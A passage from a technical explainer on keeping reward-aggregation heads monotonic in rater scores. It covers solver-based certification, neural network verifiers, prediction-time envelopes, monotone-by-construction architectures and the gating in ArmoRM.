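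The paper describes the sign test as checking that the product of the two weight matrices has no negative entries, but this does not guarantee monotonicity. Each entry sums the contributions of all paths from one input, so positive paths can outweigh negative ones. For $f(s)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, the entry is $2-1=1$, yet the reward falls from 0 to −0.5 as $s$ rises from 0 to 0.5.

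The slope program can wrongly reject a monotonic network when two units have the same crease. Where $t_i$ is exactly zero, the constraints allow either value of the switch, so the solver can choose a combination of switches that occurs on no piece of the network. For example, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-0.5)$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-0.5)$, which is monotonic, but the program turns on only the second unit and returns a slope of −1 at $s=0.5$. This error cannot make the program certify a non-monotonic network, and two units in a trained network are unlikely to have exactly the same crease.

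The minimum slope limits how far the reward can fall as scores rise. If $n$ scores run from 0 to 1 and no slope is below $-\delta$, the reward can't drop by more than $n\delta$ between any two ordered inputs. With ten raters and a minimum slope of −0.001, the largest possible drop is 0.01. The actual drop may be smaller, since a steep descent may cover only a tiny region.

For sigmoid units, *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* bounds the activation's derivative above and below with step functions, then minimises the resulting lower bound. This avoids the open question of whether an exact method exists, but a monotonic network may fail the check if the steps are too coarse.

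### The networks certified in 2020

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* combines the slope check with training. The researchers added a penalty for negative slopes at 1,024 random points, trained the network, ran the solver, and multiplied the penalty's weight by ten if the check failed. They repeated this until the network passed. They also added a small constant to the penalty, because without it the minimum slope always ended slightly below zero.

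| Data set and prediction | Inputs (monotone) | Certified network | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: reoffending within two years | 13 (4) | 68.8% correct | 68.5%, boosted trees |
| Blog Feedback: comments in the next day | 276 (8) | error 0.158 | error 0.161, deep lattice network |
| Loan Defaulter: default on a loan | 28 (5) | 65.2% correct | 65.1%, deep lattice network |
| Chest X-ray: presence of disease | 4 and an image (2) | 66.3% correct | 65.4%, deep lattice network |

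The certified networks scored slightly better on all four data sets than a deep lattice network, which is monotonic by construction and needs no solver. On COMPAS, the certified network classified about four more of the 1,235 people in the test set correctly than boosted trees did. On the X-rays, the researchers also trained the part of the network that processes the image, which they did not do for the alternatives. When they froze that part, accuracy fell to 62.3%, below every alternative. The results support the claim that certification does not reduce accuracy much, but they are weak evidence that it improves accuracy.

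The solver, Gurobi, took less than 4 seconds for a network with 100 units in its first layer, on a machine with 48 processor cores. According to the paper, an exact solution is impractical at around 1,000 whole-number variables.

### Deeper networks

In a network with several hidden layers, the slope contains products of switches from different layers. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* shows that giving each product its own variable quickly becomes unworkable. Three hidden layers of 20 units have $20^3=8{,}000$ such products, and the paper predicts that solvers could not handle a network of this size within an hour. The pair search needs only 120 switches, one for each unit in each of the two copies of the network, though solving it can still take very long.

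The paper splits a deep network into blocks of two layers and checks each block separately. A chain of monotonic blocks is monotonic, and each check takes as little computation as checking a shallow network. But a monotonic network can still fail these checks. If one block computes $t = 1-s$ and the next computes $1-t$, both blocks are decreasing and fail, although the whole network computes $1-(1-s)=s$. To avoid this, the researchers penalise negative slopes in every block during training. Their method therefore suits networks trained to be certified, and a reward network trained in the ordinary way could fail even if it is monotonic.

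The piece-by-piece check from *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* also works for deeper networks. Starting from one piece, the algorithm flips one unit at a time, uses a linear program to test whether the resulting piece exists inside the region, and continues until it finds no new pieces. It can skip units whose boundary doesn't cross the region. The algorithm was tested on safety properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. For one property, it exposed most of the faulty networks within about 10,000 pieces. The worst case grows exponentially with the number of units whose boundary crosses the region.

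### Correcting the reward at prediction time

If the check fails, retraining isn't the only option. COMET, the tool from *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, leaves the weights alone and corrects each output as the network produces it. The corrected function is a monotone envelope. The upper envelope gives an input the highest reward that the network assigns to any input at or below it:

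$$f^{\text{up}}(s)=\max\{f(t): t\le s\}.$$

This is monotonic for any network $f$. If $s\le s'$, every input below $s$ is also below $s'$, so the maximum for $s'$ is at least as large as the maximum for $s$. The lower envelope takes the minimum over all inputs at or above $s$.

In the two-rater head with coefficient 1.5, the reward falls from 0.5 at $(0.5,0)$ to 0.25 at $(1,0)$. The upper envelope raises the reward at $(1,0)$ to 0.5, and the lower envelope lowers the reward at $(0.5,0)$ to 0.25. The upper envelope equals $2s_2+0.5$ wherever $s_1$ exceeds $s_2$ by more than 0.5, so it does not depend on the first rater's score there.

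The search has to cover all the scores jointly. Suppose the highest reward below $(3,5)$ is at $(3,3)$. A search that changes only one coordinate and holds the other fixed can find $(3,3)$ from $(3,5)$, but not from $(7,5)$, because both coordinates would have to change. It may therefore give $(7,5)$ a lower reward than $(3,5)$, a violation that the envelope should remove.

The envelope can be flat in places, so it doesn't guarantee the Pareto property. For $f(s)=-s_1$ on the unit square, the upper envelope is zero everywhere, so every output ties. Adding a small positive multiple of the sum of the scores would break such ties and give the corrected reward both properties, but it wouldn't make a bad network useful.

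COMET's experiments suggest that violations are common in networks trained without a monotonicity penalty. COMET took the best ordinary ReLU network found for each of four standard data sets and counted the test points that had a counterexample partner. The share ranged from 1.39%, for a network whose income prediction should rise with capital gains, to 98.91%, for a network whose heart disease prediction should rise with blood pressure and cholesterol. The heart disease network was about 85% accurate, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. However, the count includes drops of any size, and some partners may be combinations of features that no real patient has.

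The envelope hardly changed the quality of the predictions. Accuracy on the two classification tasks stayed at 85% and 84%. The squared error in predicting fuel consumption moved from 9.33 to between 9.19 and 9.63, depending on which features had to be monotone. COMET can also retrain the network on the counterexamples it finds. This cut the number of counterexamples on test data by 62% on average, but some usually remained, so the guarantee still depends on the envelope.

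Run time is the main obstacle. Finding the worst counterexample pair for a single feature took 48.29 minutes on the fuel network, which had three layers with 12 hidden units each. A prediction from the envelope took a few seconds, because one of the two inputs is already fixed and the solver searches only for the other. That is acceptable for a loan application, but reward networks score outputs in bulk during training, and a million rewards at three seconds each would take 35 days on one processor. The delay also grows with the size of the network. A developer would do better to certify the head once, after which each reward requires only an ordinary run of the network.

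### Bounds from straight lines

Most of the progress since 2020 has come from programs built specifically for neural networks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that SMT and MILP methods typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. The α,β-CROWN verifier instead encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines:

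$$\alpha\,t\;\le\;\max(0,t)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(t-l),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

It works backward from the output, substituting these lines layer by layer until only the inputs remain. This gives a linear lower bound on the output that holds over the whole region. On a box, the signs of a linear function's coefficients identify a corner where it reaches its minimum. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and the graphics processor can run tens of thousands of passes in parallel.

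For the two-rater head with coefficient 0.5, the lines around the undecided unit are $0.25t$ and $0.25t+0.375$, if we choose $\alpha=0.25$. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the amounts by which the two scores rise from $s$ to $s'$. Substituting the lines gives

$$f(s')-f(s)\;\ge\;0.875\,\delta_1+1.125\,\delta_2-0.1875.$$

When both increases are zero, this gives the same false alarm of −0.1875 as the linear program. If both raters must instead prefer $s'$ by at least 0.1, the bound is $+0.0125$, which proves the Pareto property with that margin without branching.

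If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and whose output plus 2.5 should never be negative. The first lower bound on that sum is −2.1, but the counterexample that the verifier reports doesn't violate the property when the network runs on it. Splitting one ReLU into its active and inactive cases gives bounds of −1.8 and −2, again with false counterexamples. Another round of splits produces four subproblems. Two have a bound of 0.4 and are proved, a third has a bound of −0.3 and a false counterexample, and the last has a bound of −1.4 and a real counterexample, which ends the search. Zhang and colleagues show that starting with the subproblem that seems most likely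 to contain a counterexample would have avoided two of these steps. On image classifiers, this ordering made verification up to 80 times faster, with the largest gains where a counterexample existed.

Before attempting a proof, α,β-CROWN runs a quick search for counterexamples by following the gradient from many starting points. If a reward network violates the property, this search may be enough to show it.

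### Why exact monotonicity is awkward for these tools

A verifier can split the input region instead of the ReLUs, which Li and colleagues recommend for control problems because they usually have few inputs. Input splitting never finishes on the pair query for exact monotonicity, because however small the boxes become, some box contains identical inputs $s=s'$ at the point where a ReLU switches between off and on. The true reward difference there is zero, but the verifier's linear bounds are slightly loose, so the computed lower bound stays just below zero. For the two-rater head, splitting the ReLU in each copy settles the question in four cases.

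A developer who prefers to split the inputs can ask for a proof that the reward never drops by more than a small tolerance, such as 0.001. Li and colleagues use a tolerance for a similar reason when they verify that a controlled machine settles at its resting point. A margin on the raters' preferences also helps because it excludes pairs of identical inputs.

The pair query is also difficult because α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, and $s\le s'$ doesn't describe a box. Li and colleagues rewrite such conditions so that, on each small box, the verifier must show either that the condition fails or that the conclusion holds.

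The slope query avoids both problems because its region is a plain box of scores and the lowest slope can be strictly positive. α,β-CROWN can add the steps of the gradient calculation to the network and bound the slopes like any other output. This is the modern counterpart of the 2020 method, and it works through deep networks layer by layer, without a variable for every path. For the head with coefficient 0.5, one pass gives a minimum slope of 0.5 in $s_1$ and 1 in $s_2$, which completes the proof.

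Checking slopes can't entirely replace comparing pairs of inputs, because a head may have a negative slope in a small region and still never reverse a preference larger than the margin. The head with coefficient 1.5 is an example for margins above 0.1. Proving this property requires comparing distant points, so the query needs two copies of the head.

### Tracking two copies together

The simplest way to verify a two-copy property is to treat the two copies as one ordinary network. Athavale and colleagues do this with Marabou, an SMT-based verifier that they extended to handle a classifier's confidence. They tested it on four networks trained on public data and found both proofs and counterexamples.

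This approach ignores how similar the two copies are. The false alarm of −0.1875 arises because the straight lines let a unit be at the top of its range in one copy and at the bottom in the other, even when both copies receive the same input. A relational verifier bounds the difference between matching units directly. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, and never rises faster than its input. In the head with coefficient 0.5, the undecided unit's input rises by $\delta_1-\delta_2$, so its output rises by at most $\delta_1$, and

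$$f(s')-f(s)\;\ge\;\delta_1+\delta_2-0.5\,\delta_1\;=\;0.5\,\delta_1+\delta_2\;\ge\;0.$$

This proves exact monotonicity without any splitting.

The standard query format, VNN-LIB, now supports such reasoning by letting a query declare one network as a copy of another. This does not help a tool that accepts the new syntax but merges the copies into one network.

### What current verifiers can handle

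Published run times mostly concern local robustness, which requires that an image classifier give the same answer for every picture within a small distance of a given one. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, ran α,β-CROWN on 100 such problems for each of five networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem on an eight-core processor. Three of the networks show the range:

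| Network | ReLUs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 units | 512 | 89 | 4 | 7 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 units | 1,024 | 51 | 2 | 47 |
| Objects, convolutional | 6,244 | 70 | 1 | 29 |

The network with 1,024 ReLUs had more undecided problems than the one with 6,244, so size alone is a poor predictor of difficulty, which also depends on depth, layer type and the width of the region. Ren and colleagues' method skips levels of the branching tree and reduces run time by 17% to 29% on average, but it decides only a few more problems.

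Tighter bounds can make a larger difference. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) improved Marabou by bounding a few selected units jointly instead of one by one. They allowed 14,100 seconds (nearly four hours) per problem on two-core machines. For a digit classifier with eight layers of 100 units, the standard version solved 33 of 100 problems, and the improved version solved 98, at an average of 294 seconds. Bounding nearly all units jointly took so much computation that none of the problems were solved.

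The annual competition offers the fairest comparison between tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. The organisers ran all tools on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their settings before seeing the final tests. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 contest again used standard hardware and file formats for networks and properties.

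These figures don't carry over directly to monotonicity. A robustness query covers a small neighbourhood, in which most ReLUs stay active or inactive and need no switch. Monotonicity covers the whole box of scores, where many more units are undecided, and a pair query doubles their number. But splitting the region is much more effective when there are few inputs, and an aggregation head may have ten, while an image classifier has hundreds or thousands.

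The networks certified for monotonicity in 2020 predicted outcomes such as reoffending and loan default, and none was a reward network. But a reward head that combines ten judges' scores into one reward has the same form and is no larger. If it had one hidden layer of 100 units, certifying it would require ten mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), one to check the reward's slope in each score, with at most 100 binary variables each. The COMPAS results suggest that a MILP solver could finish these in seconds or minutes, so a developer could repeat the check after every retraining.

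## Networks that are monotone by construction

A developer can avoid the monotonicity check by choosing a network design that is monotonic for every setting of the weights. Wurm describes this as replacing a co-NP-complete check with a syntactic invariant, which anyone can confirm by reading the network's formula. The guarantee still holds after retraining and applies to all scores, however large. But the design may also rule out useful monotonic functions.

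### Non-negative weights

The oldest design makes every weight non-negative and leaves only the biases unconstrained. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) traces it to 1993. If $s\le s'$, a first-layer unit with weights $w\ge 0$ computes $w\cdot s+b\le w\cdot s'+b$, and a non-decreasing activation function preserves this order. The first layer's outputs are therefore ordered like its inputs, and the same argument applies to each later layer, up to the reward. To train such a network, one can use $|w|$ or $w^2$ as the weight and let gradient descent adjust $w$ freely.

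With ReLUs, this design can represent only convex functions, whose slopes never decrease along a straight line. A ReLU is convex, and adding convex functions with non-negative weights or feeding them into another ReLU gives a convex function again. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give $\sqrt{x}$ on the interval from 0 to 1 as an example that no such network $g$ can match to within less than $\tfrac18$. If the largest error is $c$, convexity gives

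$$g(\tfrac14)\;\le\;\tfrac34\,g(0)+\tfrac14\,g(1)\;\le\;\tfrac14+c,$$

while $\sqrt{1/4}=\tfrac12$ requires $g(\tfrac14)\ge\tfrac12-c$. Both can hold only if $c\ge\tfrac18$.

Convexity is a serious defect in a reward head. Suppose two raters score answers from 0 to 10. Convexity gives $f(5,5)\le\tfrac12 f(10,0)+\tfrac12 f(0,10)$, so an acceptable answer that both raters score 5 can never get a higher reward than both an answer scored $(10,0)$ and one scored $(0,10)$.

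Bounded activation functions such as the sigmoid remove the convexity, but they are nearly flat at both ends, which slows training. Depth matters too. Mikulincer and Reichman study threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted sum reaches some level and 0 otherwise. One hidden layer of these units, with non-negative weights, cannot give $(1,1)$ a reward of 1 and $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ a reward of 0. Any unit that switches on between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ is also on at $(2,0)$ or $(0,2)$, so the rewards of those two points add up to at least 1. (The printed example leaves out $(0,0)$. Without that point, two units and an output constant of −1 fit the data.)

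### Activations that bend both ways

Runje and Shankaranarayana keep the non-negative weights and vary the activation functions. Reflecting a ReLU gives $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)=\min(0,t)$, which also never falls but is concave. In their layers some units use the ReLU, some use its reflection, and the rest use a bounded function made from the two. The layer-by-layer proof still applies because none of the three functions ever falls. The head

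$$f(s_1,s_2)=\min(0,\,s_1-5)+\min(0,\,s_2-5)$$

gives 0 to the answer scored $(5,5)$ and −5 to both $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$, so it prefers the compromise.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that the bounded activation function is unnecessary. Four layers with non-negative weights can approximate any monotonic function if the layers alternate between ReLUs and reflected ReLUs. The proof relies on two such layers approximating a threshold unit. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(\min(0,\alpha t-0.5)+1)$ rises from 0 to 1 around $t=0$, more steeply as $\alpha$ increases.

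They also proved that ordinary ReLUs are enough if every weight is non-positive and the number of layers is even. Each layer then reverses the order of its inputs, and an even number of reversals restores it. But this version is hard to train. If all inputs are positive and the constants start at zero, every first-layer unit outputs zero and the gradient vanishes. Sartor and colleagues therefore let the sign of each weight select the activation. With $W^+$ for the positive entries of a weight matrix and $W^-$ for the negative ones, their layer computes

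$$W^{+}\,\sigma(x)+W^{-}\,\sigma(-x)+b.$$

The first term rises with $x$. In the second, $\sigma(-x)$ falls as $x$ rises, but its weights are negative, so the term also rises. The layer is therefore monotonic for every matrix $W$, so $W$ can be trained without constraints.

*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies the idea to networks that learn a separate curve for each connection. A list of coefficients defines each curve, and the curve rises if the coefficients do. The paper's network, MKAN, computes each coefficient by adding $e^{\omega}$, which is positive for every $\omega$, to the previous one. A single-layer MKAN head is Sprejer and colleagues' additive model of ten judges with every curve forced to rise. Sprejer and colleagues didn't test that restriction, so how much it reduces accuracy is unknown.

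### Minima, maxima and grids

A min-max network avoids the convexity problem differently. It computes linear functions with non-negative weights, sorts them into groups, takes the maximum within each group and returns the smallest of these maxima:

$$f(s)=\min_k\;\max_{j\in G_k}\;\big(w_j\cdot s+b_j\big),\qquad w_j\ge 0.$$

If $s\le s'$, each linear function is at least as large at $s'$ as at $s$. The same is therefore true of each group's maximum and of the smallest of these maxima. Two groups with one function each are enough to represent $\min(s_1,s_2)$, a head that rewards an answer according to its least satisfied rater.

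Min-max networks can approximate every continuous monotonic function, but Runje and Shankaranarayana report that they work poorly in practice, as does *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*. More recently, however, *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) found the original design and a smoothed successor effective on six public data sets, and the smoothed version was among the most accurate in Krasnov and colleagues' comparison.

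A lattice stores a value at each corner of a grid and interpolates between them. For two scores between 0 and 1, the corner values $\theta_{00}$, $\theta_{10}$, $\theta_{01}$ and $\theta_{11}$ give

$$f=(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\,\theta_{00}+s_1(1-s_2)\,\theta_{10}+(1-s_1)s_2\,\theta_{01}+s_1s_2\,\theta_{11}.$$

The slope in $s_1$ is $(1-s_2)(\theta_{10}-\theta_{00})+s_2(\theta_{11}-\theta_{01})$, a weighted average of the two differences between neighbouring corners. If neither difference is negative, the slope isn't either, so inequalities on the corner values guarantee monotonicity. The number of inequalities grows quickly with the number of raters $n$, because one grid cell has $2^n$ corners, which is 1,024 for ten raters and 524,288 for nineteen. Practical systems combine many small lattices, each receiving a few of the inputs.

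### A bounded network plus a linear term

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, allow negative weights. They limit how steep the network can be and then add enough slope to cancel any fall:

$$f(s)=g(s)+\lambda\sum_i s_i,\qquad -\lambda\le\frac{\partial g}{\partial s_i}\le\lambda\;\text{ for every } i.$$

The slope of $g$ in each score is kept between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. The slope of $f$ is the slope of $g$ plus $\lambda$, so it lies between 0 and $2\lambda$, which proves that $f$ is monotone. To keep $g$ within its limit, the weight matrices are rescaled so that the product of their norms is at most $\lambda$.

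The limit has to apply to each slope separately. If it applied to the length of the gradient instead, $g$ could not have slope $-\lambda$ in two scores at once, since that gradient has length $\sqrt2\,\lambda$, and so the reward could never be flat in both. Ordinary ReLU networks also can't use all of the permitted slope. With weights rescaled for $\lambda=1$, they can't even represent $|x|$. Nolte and colleagues replace the ReLUs with a function that sorts the units' values in small groups, which passes slopes on without shrinking them. The main remaining restriction is that the reward's slope in each score can't exceed $2\lambda$, so a network with too small a $\lambda$ can't fit data that call for a steeper reward.

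The LHCb experiment at CERN uses this design to decide in real time which particle collisions to keep. Physicists want a collision to score higher the more unusual it is, but the simulated training data contain no examples of undiscovered physics and label many unusual collisions as background. The design guarantees monotonicity even where there are no training data, which helps here and would also help with a chatbot whose answers drift away from those that raters compared.

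### Accuracy on standard data

Sartor and colleagues compared the designs on public data sets. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for COMPAS and Loan Defaulter, and the error for the other two data sets.

| Design | COMPAS | Loan Defaulter | Blog Feedback | Auto MPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoids | 69.3 | 65.2 | 0.154 | 10.31 |
| Min-max | 67.8 | 64.9 | 0.163 | 10.14 |
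| Deep lattice | 67.9 | 65.1 | 0.161 | 13.34 |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 69.2 | 65.3 | 0.154 | 8.37 |
| Nolte and colleagues | 69.3 | 65.4 | 0.160 | 7.58 |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5 | 65.4 | 0.149 | 7.34 |
| Unrestricted, certified by a solver | 68.8 | 65.2 | 0.159 | – |

The newer designs match or beat the solver-certified networks on nearly every entry, and they need no solver. Differences among the newer designs mean little, since 0.2 percentage points on COMPAS is two or three people in the test set. Runje and Shankaranarayana averaged the best five of ten runs, which raises their figures. They also reported only 67.3% on COMPAS for networks with non-negative weights, two points less than the sigmoid version in the table, so activation and tuning can matter more than the choice of design.

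Krasnov and colleagues repeated an established protocol with 21 random splits per data set. MKAN and the smoothed min-max network scored almost the same on COMPAS (69.6% and 69.5%), but the min-max network scored higher on heart disease (91.3% against 89.6%). They also tested random monotonic polynomials with six inputs. The median squared error was 0.05 for MKAN and 0.02 for the smoothed min-max network, but 16,063 for the same kind of curve-based network without the monotonicity constraint. The constraint can therefore prevent severe overfitting when the target is monotonic. Networks that are monotone by construction can also be small. Runje and Shankaranarayana's network for loans had 177 parameters, compared with 8,502 for the certified network.

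### Exact ranges from two evaluations

On a box of scores, a monotonic network takes its lowest value at the lowest corner and its highest at the highest corner. Evaluating these two corners therefore gives the exact range of the reward, whatever the size of the network.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses this fact to prove that physical systems stay out of unsafe states. Its max-monotone network has several branches and returns the smallest of their outputs. One branch takes the largest single input, and each of the others takes the maximum of several linear functions with non-negative weights, as in a min-max network. Every branch then passes its number through a small monotonic network with one input. The design is monotonic by the min-max argument, and Alavi and colleagues prove that it can approximate any continuous monotonic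 function with bounded slopes. Because the physical systems are also monotonic, checking the corners of a few boxes is enough. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables in 787 seconds, using 13,666 simulator queries, while one older method ran out of memory and another found no proof within 12 hours. Run time also depends on the system, and a model of protein synthesis with 1,000 variables took almost four hours. A reward head with ten inputs is much smaller than either, but nobody seems to have tried the design on rewards.

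Some inputs to a head shouldn't have a fixed direction. Length is one, because a longer answer may be better or worse. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, subtract one monotonic network from another, $\Phi=\Phi_+-\Phi_-$. The difference can rise and fall, so it is not monotonic in general, but over a box from $l$ to $u$ it always lies between

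$$\Phi_+(l)-\Phi_-(u)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi_+(u)-\Phi_-(l).$$

On the benchmarks, the share of variance explained by the monotone networks was at most 0.011 lower than for unrestricted networks. For networks with eight layers, computing the range took 0.21 milliseconds, compared with 54 milliseconds for CROWN and 4,330 milliseconds for its optimised version, α-CROWN. The range was 5% wider than α-CROWN's. For networks with two layers, however, it was almost six times as wide as the true range. Adding the width of the range to the training loss can reduce this excess width.

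These ranges do not show whether the reward rises with the raters' scores. A head that uses the same subtraction can still be monotonic in the scores if only $\Phi_+$ receives the scores and both networks receive the length.

### From rater scores to a reward

All of these designs can serve as an aggregation head, which takes as input a score for each rater or attribute, such as helpfulness. If every rater scores $B$ above $A$, then the score vectors satisfy $s^A\le s^B$, and monotonicity gives $f(s^A)\le f(s^B)$. This is the Pareto property with ties allowed, and it holds for all score vectors.

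The strict property needs one more term, because a monotonic head can be flat. The small multiple of the summed scores that would break ties in COMET's envelope works here too:

$$F(s)=f(s)+\varepsilon\sum_i s_i,\qquad\varepsilon>0.$$

If each of $n$ raters prefers $B$ by at least $m$, then $B$'s reward is higher by at least $\varepsilon nm$. With ten raters, a preference of one point and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the gain is at least 0.1. In Nolte and colleagues' design, limiting the slopes of $g$ to slightly less than $\lambda$ guarantees this. A very small $\varepsilon$ may be useless on real hardware. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart, so a smaller gain can disappear in rounding.

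The constraint fixes the earlier example with three raters, in which Bradley-Terry training gave helpfulness a weight of −0.25 and harmlessness a weight of −0.37. If neither weight may be negative, the best fit to the same rankings is about 0.21 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, with a loss only about 1% higher. The unanimously preferred output $A'$ now scores higher than $A$, but only by 0.002. However, the head ignores the third rater. The Pareto property permits this, so a developer who objects needs a further requirement, such as a minimum weight for each rater.

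### What the restriction costs

In the limit of large networks, the restriction to monotonic heads costs nothing. Any continuous reward rule that has the Pareto property on a box is monotonic there, and sufficiently large monotonic networks can approximate every continuous monotonic function as closely as one likes. Mikulincer and Reichman prove this for threshold units with non-negative weights in four layers. The core of the proof is a network that reproduces any list of $N$ examples whose rewards never contradict the order of their scores. With $d$ raters it needs $dN+2N$ units, and the following construction has exactly that size:

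1. For each example and each rater, a first-layer unit switches on if the new output's score is at least the example's score.
2. For each example, a second-layer unit switches on if all $d$ of its first-layer units are on, which means that every rater scores the new output at least as high as the example.
3. Number the examples by increasing reward. Unit $i$ of the third layer switches on if the new output matches or exceeds example $i$ or any later example.
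4. The output starts from the lowest reward and adds, for each active unit $i$, the step from reward $i-1$ to reward $i$.

A new output receives the highest reward among the examples it matches or exceeds for every rater. With examples on an increasingly fine grid, the network can approximate any continuous monotonic function. The network is a step function that gives many outputs the same reward, and adding a small multiple of the sum of the scores breaks these ties. Approximation errors can then misorder only pairs on which the raters disagree, because the head orders every unanimous pair correctly by construction.

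Finite size is another matter. For scores between 0 and 1 and a target whose slope never exceeds $L$, Mikulincer and Reichman's bound on the number of units for an error of $\varepsilon$ is

$$(d+2)\left(\frac{L\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}.$$

With $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 800 units for two raters, about 26,000 for three and about $10^{16}$ for ten. The bound is for the hardest targets, and arbitrary functions of ten inputs are also hard for unrestricted networks to approximate. A separate theorem gives a monotonic function that unrestricted threshold networks can approximate with a number of units polynomial in $d$, while every threshold network with non-negative weights needs exponentially many to get within $\tfrac12$. The function comes from the theory of logic circuits, and nothing suggests that people's preferences combine in a similar way. If a monotonic design proved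 too restrictive, a developer could train an unrestricted head and certify it with a solver or correct it with COMET's envelope.

### Reward models with a gate

Several open reward models already score attributes first and combine them afterwards. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, predicts 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Each score is a linear function of the answer's embedding, so the attributes are linear raters. A second network, the gate, reads only the prompt $x$ and assigns each attribute a weight. The reward for an answer $y$ is

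$$R(x,y)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,r_i(x,y),\qquad g_i(x)>0,\quad\sum_i g_i(x)=1.$$

ArmoRM can give safety more weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and less when it asks for help with algebra. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with the better answer labelled, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model built on the same 8-billion-parameter base.

Two answers to the same prompt have the same weights, so the difference in reward is $\sum_i g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y')-r_i(x,y)\big)$. If $y'$ has the higher score on every attribute, every term is positive. The formula therefore satisfies both monotonicity and the strict Pareto property between answers to one prompt. The gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs, but they don't need to be verified, because the gate's final softmax makes the weights positive whatever those layers compute. Neither property is guaranteed between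 answers to different prompts, but standard training never compares such answers.

If the gate also takes the answer as input, the guarantee fails. Suppose answer $A$ scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and answer $B$ scores 0.9 and 0.4. With the same weights for both answers, $B$'s total is 0.1 higher. But if the gate assigns weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to $A$, and 0.2 and 0.8 to $B$, then $A$ gets $0.72+0.03=0.75$ and $B$ gets $0.18+0.32=0.50$.

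The length correction in ArmoRM can break monotonicity too. Wang and colleagues found that most attribute scores rise with verbosity, so they subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute before applying the gate: $r_i'=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}$. They choose $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference data set. Suppose the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7, its correction is 0.6, and verbosity enters only through this correction. The reward is then

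$$0.7\,(h-0.6\,v)=0.7\,h-0.42\,v.$$

An answer with $h=0.5$ and $v=0.3$ gets 0.224, while one with $h=0.6$ and $v=0.6$ gets 0.168, even though it is higher on both attributes. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, found a weak effect in this direction. Pushing ArmoRM's internal state towards verbosity lowered the reward by 0.0032 per unit, while pushing it towards helpfulness raised the reward by 0.0079.

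This is a violation if the verbosity score represents a rater who likes long answers, because the reward falls as that rater's score rises. If the developer instead lists brevity as an attribute, with score $-v$, its weight is $+0.42$ and the same formula is monotonic. The developer therefore has to declare the direction of each attribute before anyone can say whether the head is monotonic.

### After ArmoRM

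*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) studies five reward models, of which only ArmoRM has separate attribute scores. Some systems newer than ArmoRM take the weights from the user, including two described in *UniARM* (2026). GenARM trains one reward model per objective and adds their scores, weighted by a preference vector, which preserves the monotonicity guarantee as long as no weight is negative. PARM uses the vector to blend parameters inside a single model, so its output is not a weighted sum of separate scores and the argument for the guarantee doesn't apply.

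Other methods change the weights during training. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one scheme that favours low-scoring attributes and another that favours attributes with recent gains. If all answers under comparison share the current weights, their ranking stays monotonic. If a scheme computes weights from each answer's own scores, monotonicity depends on the formula. Weights proportional to $1/s_i$ turn the reward into the harmonic mean, which rises with every positive score. Weights proportional to $e^{-5s_i}$ also favour the weaker attribute, but the resulting reward falls from 0.055 to 0.017 when the scores rise from $(0.3,\,0)$ to $(1,\,0.01)$.

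Fixed weights did nearly as well as the alternatives in that paper's tests. A chatbot trained with equal weights averaged 78.9 out of 100 on three sets of prompts, with ArmoRM as the judge. The two schemes with changing weights scored 78.7 and 78.9, and the paper's own method scored 79.5.

### When the predicted scores are wrong

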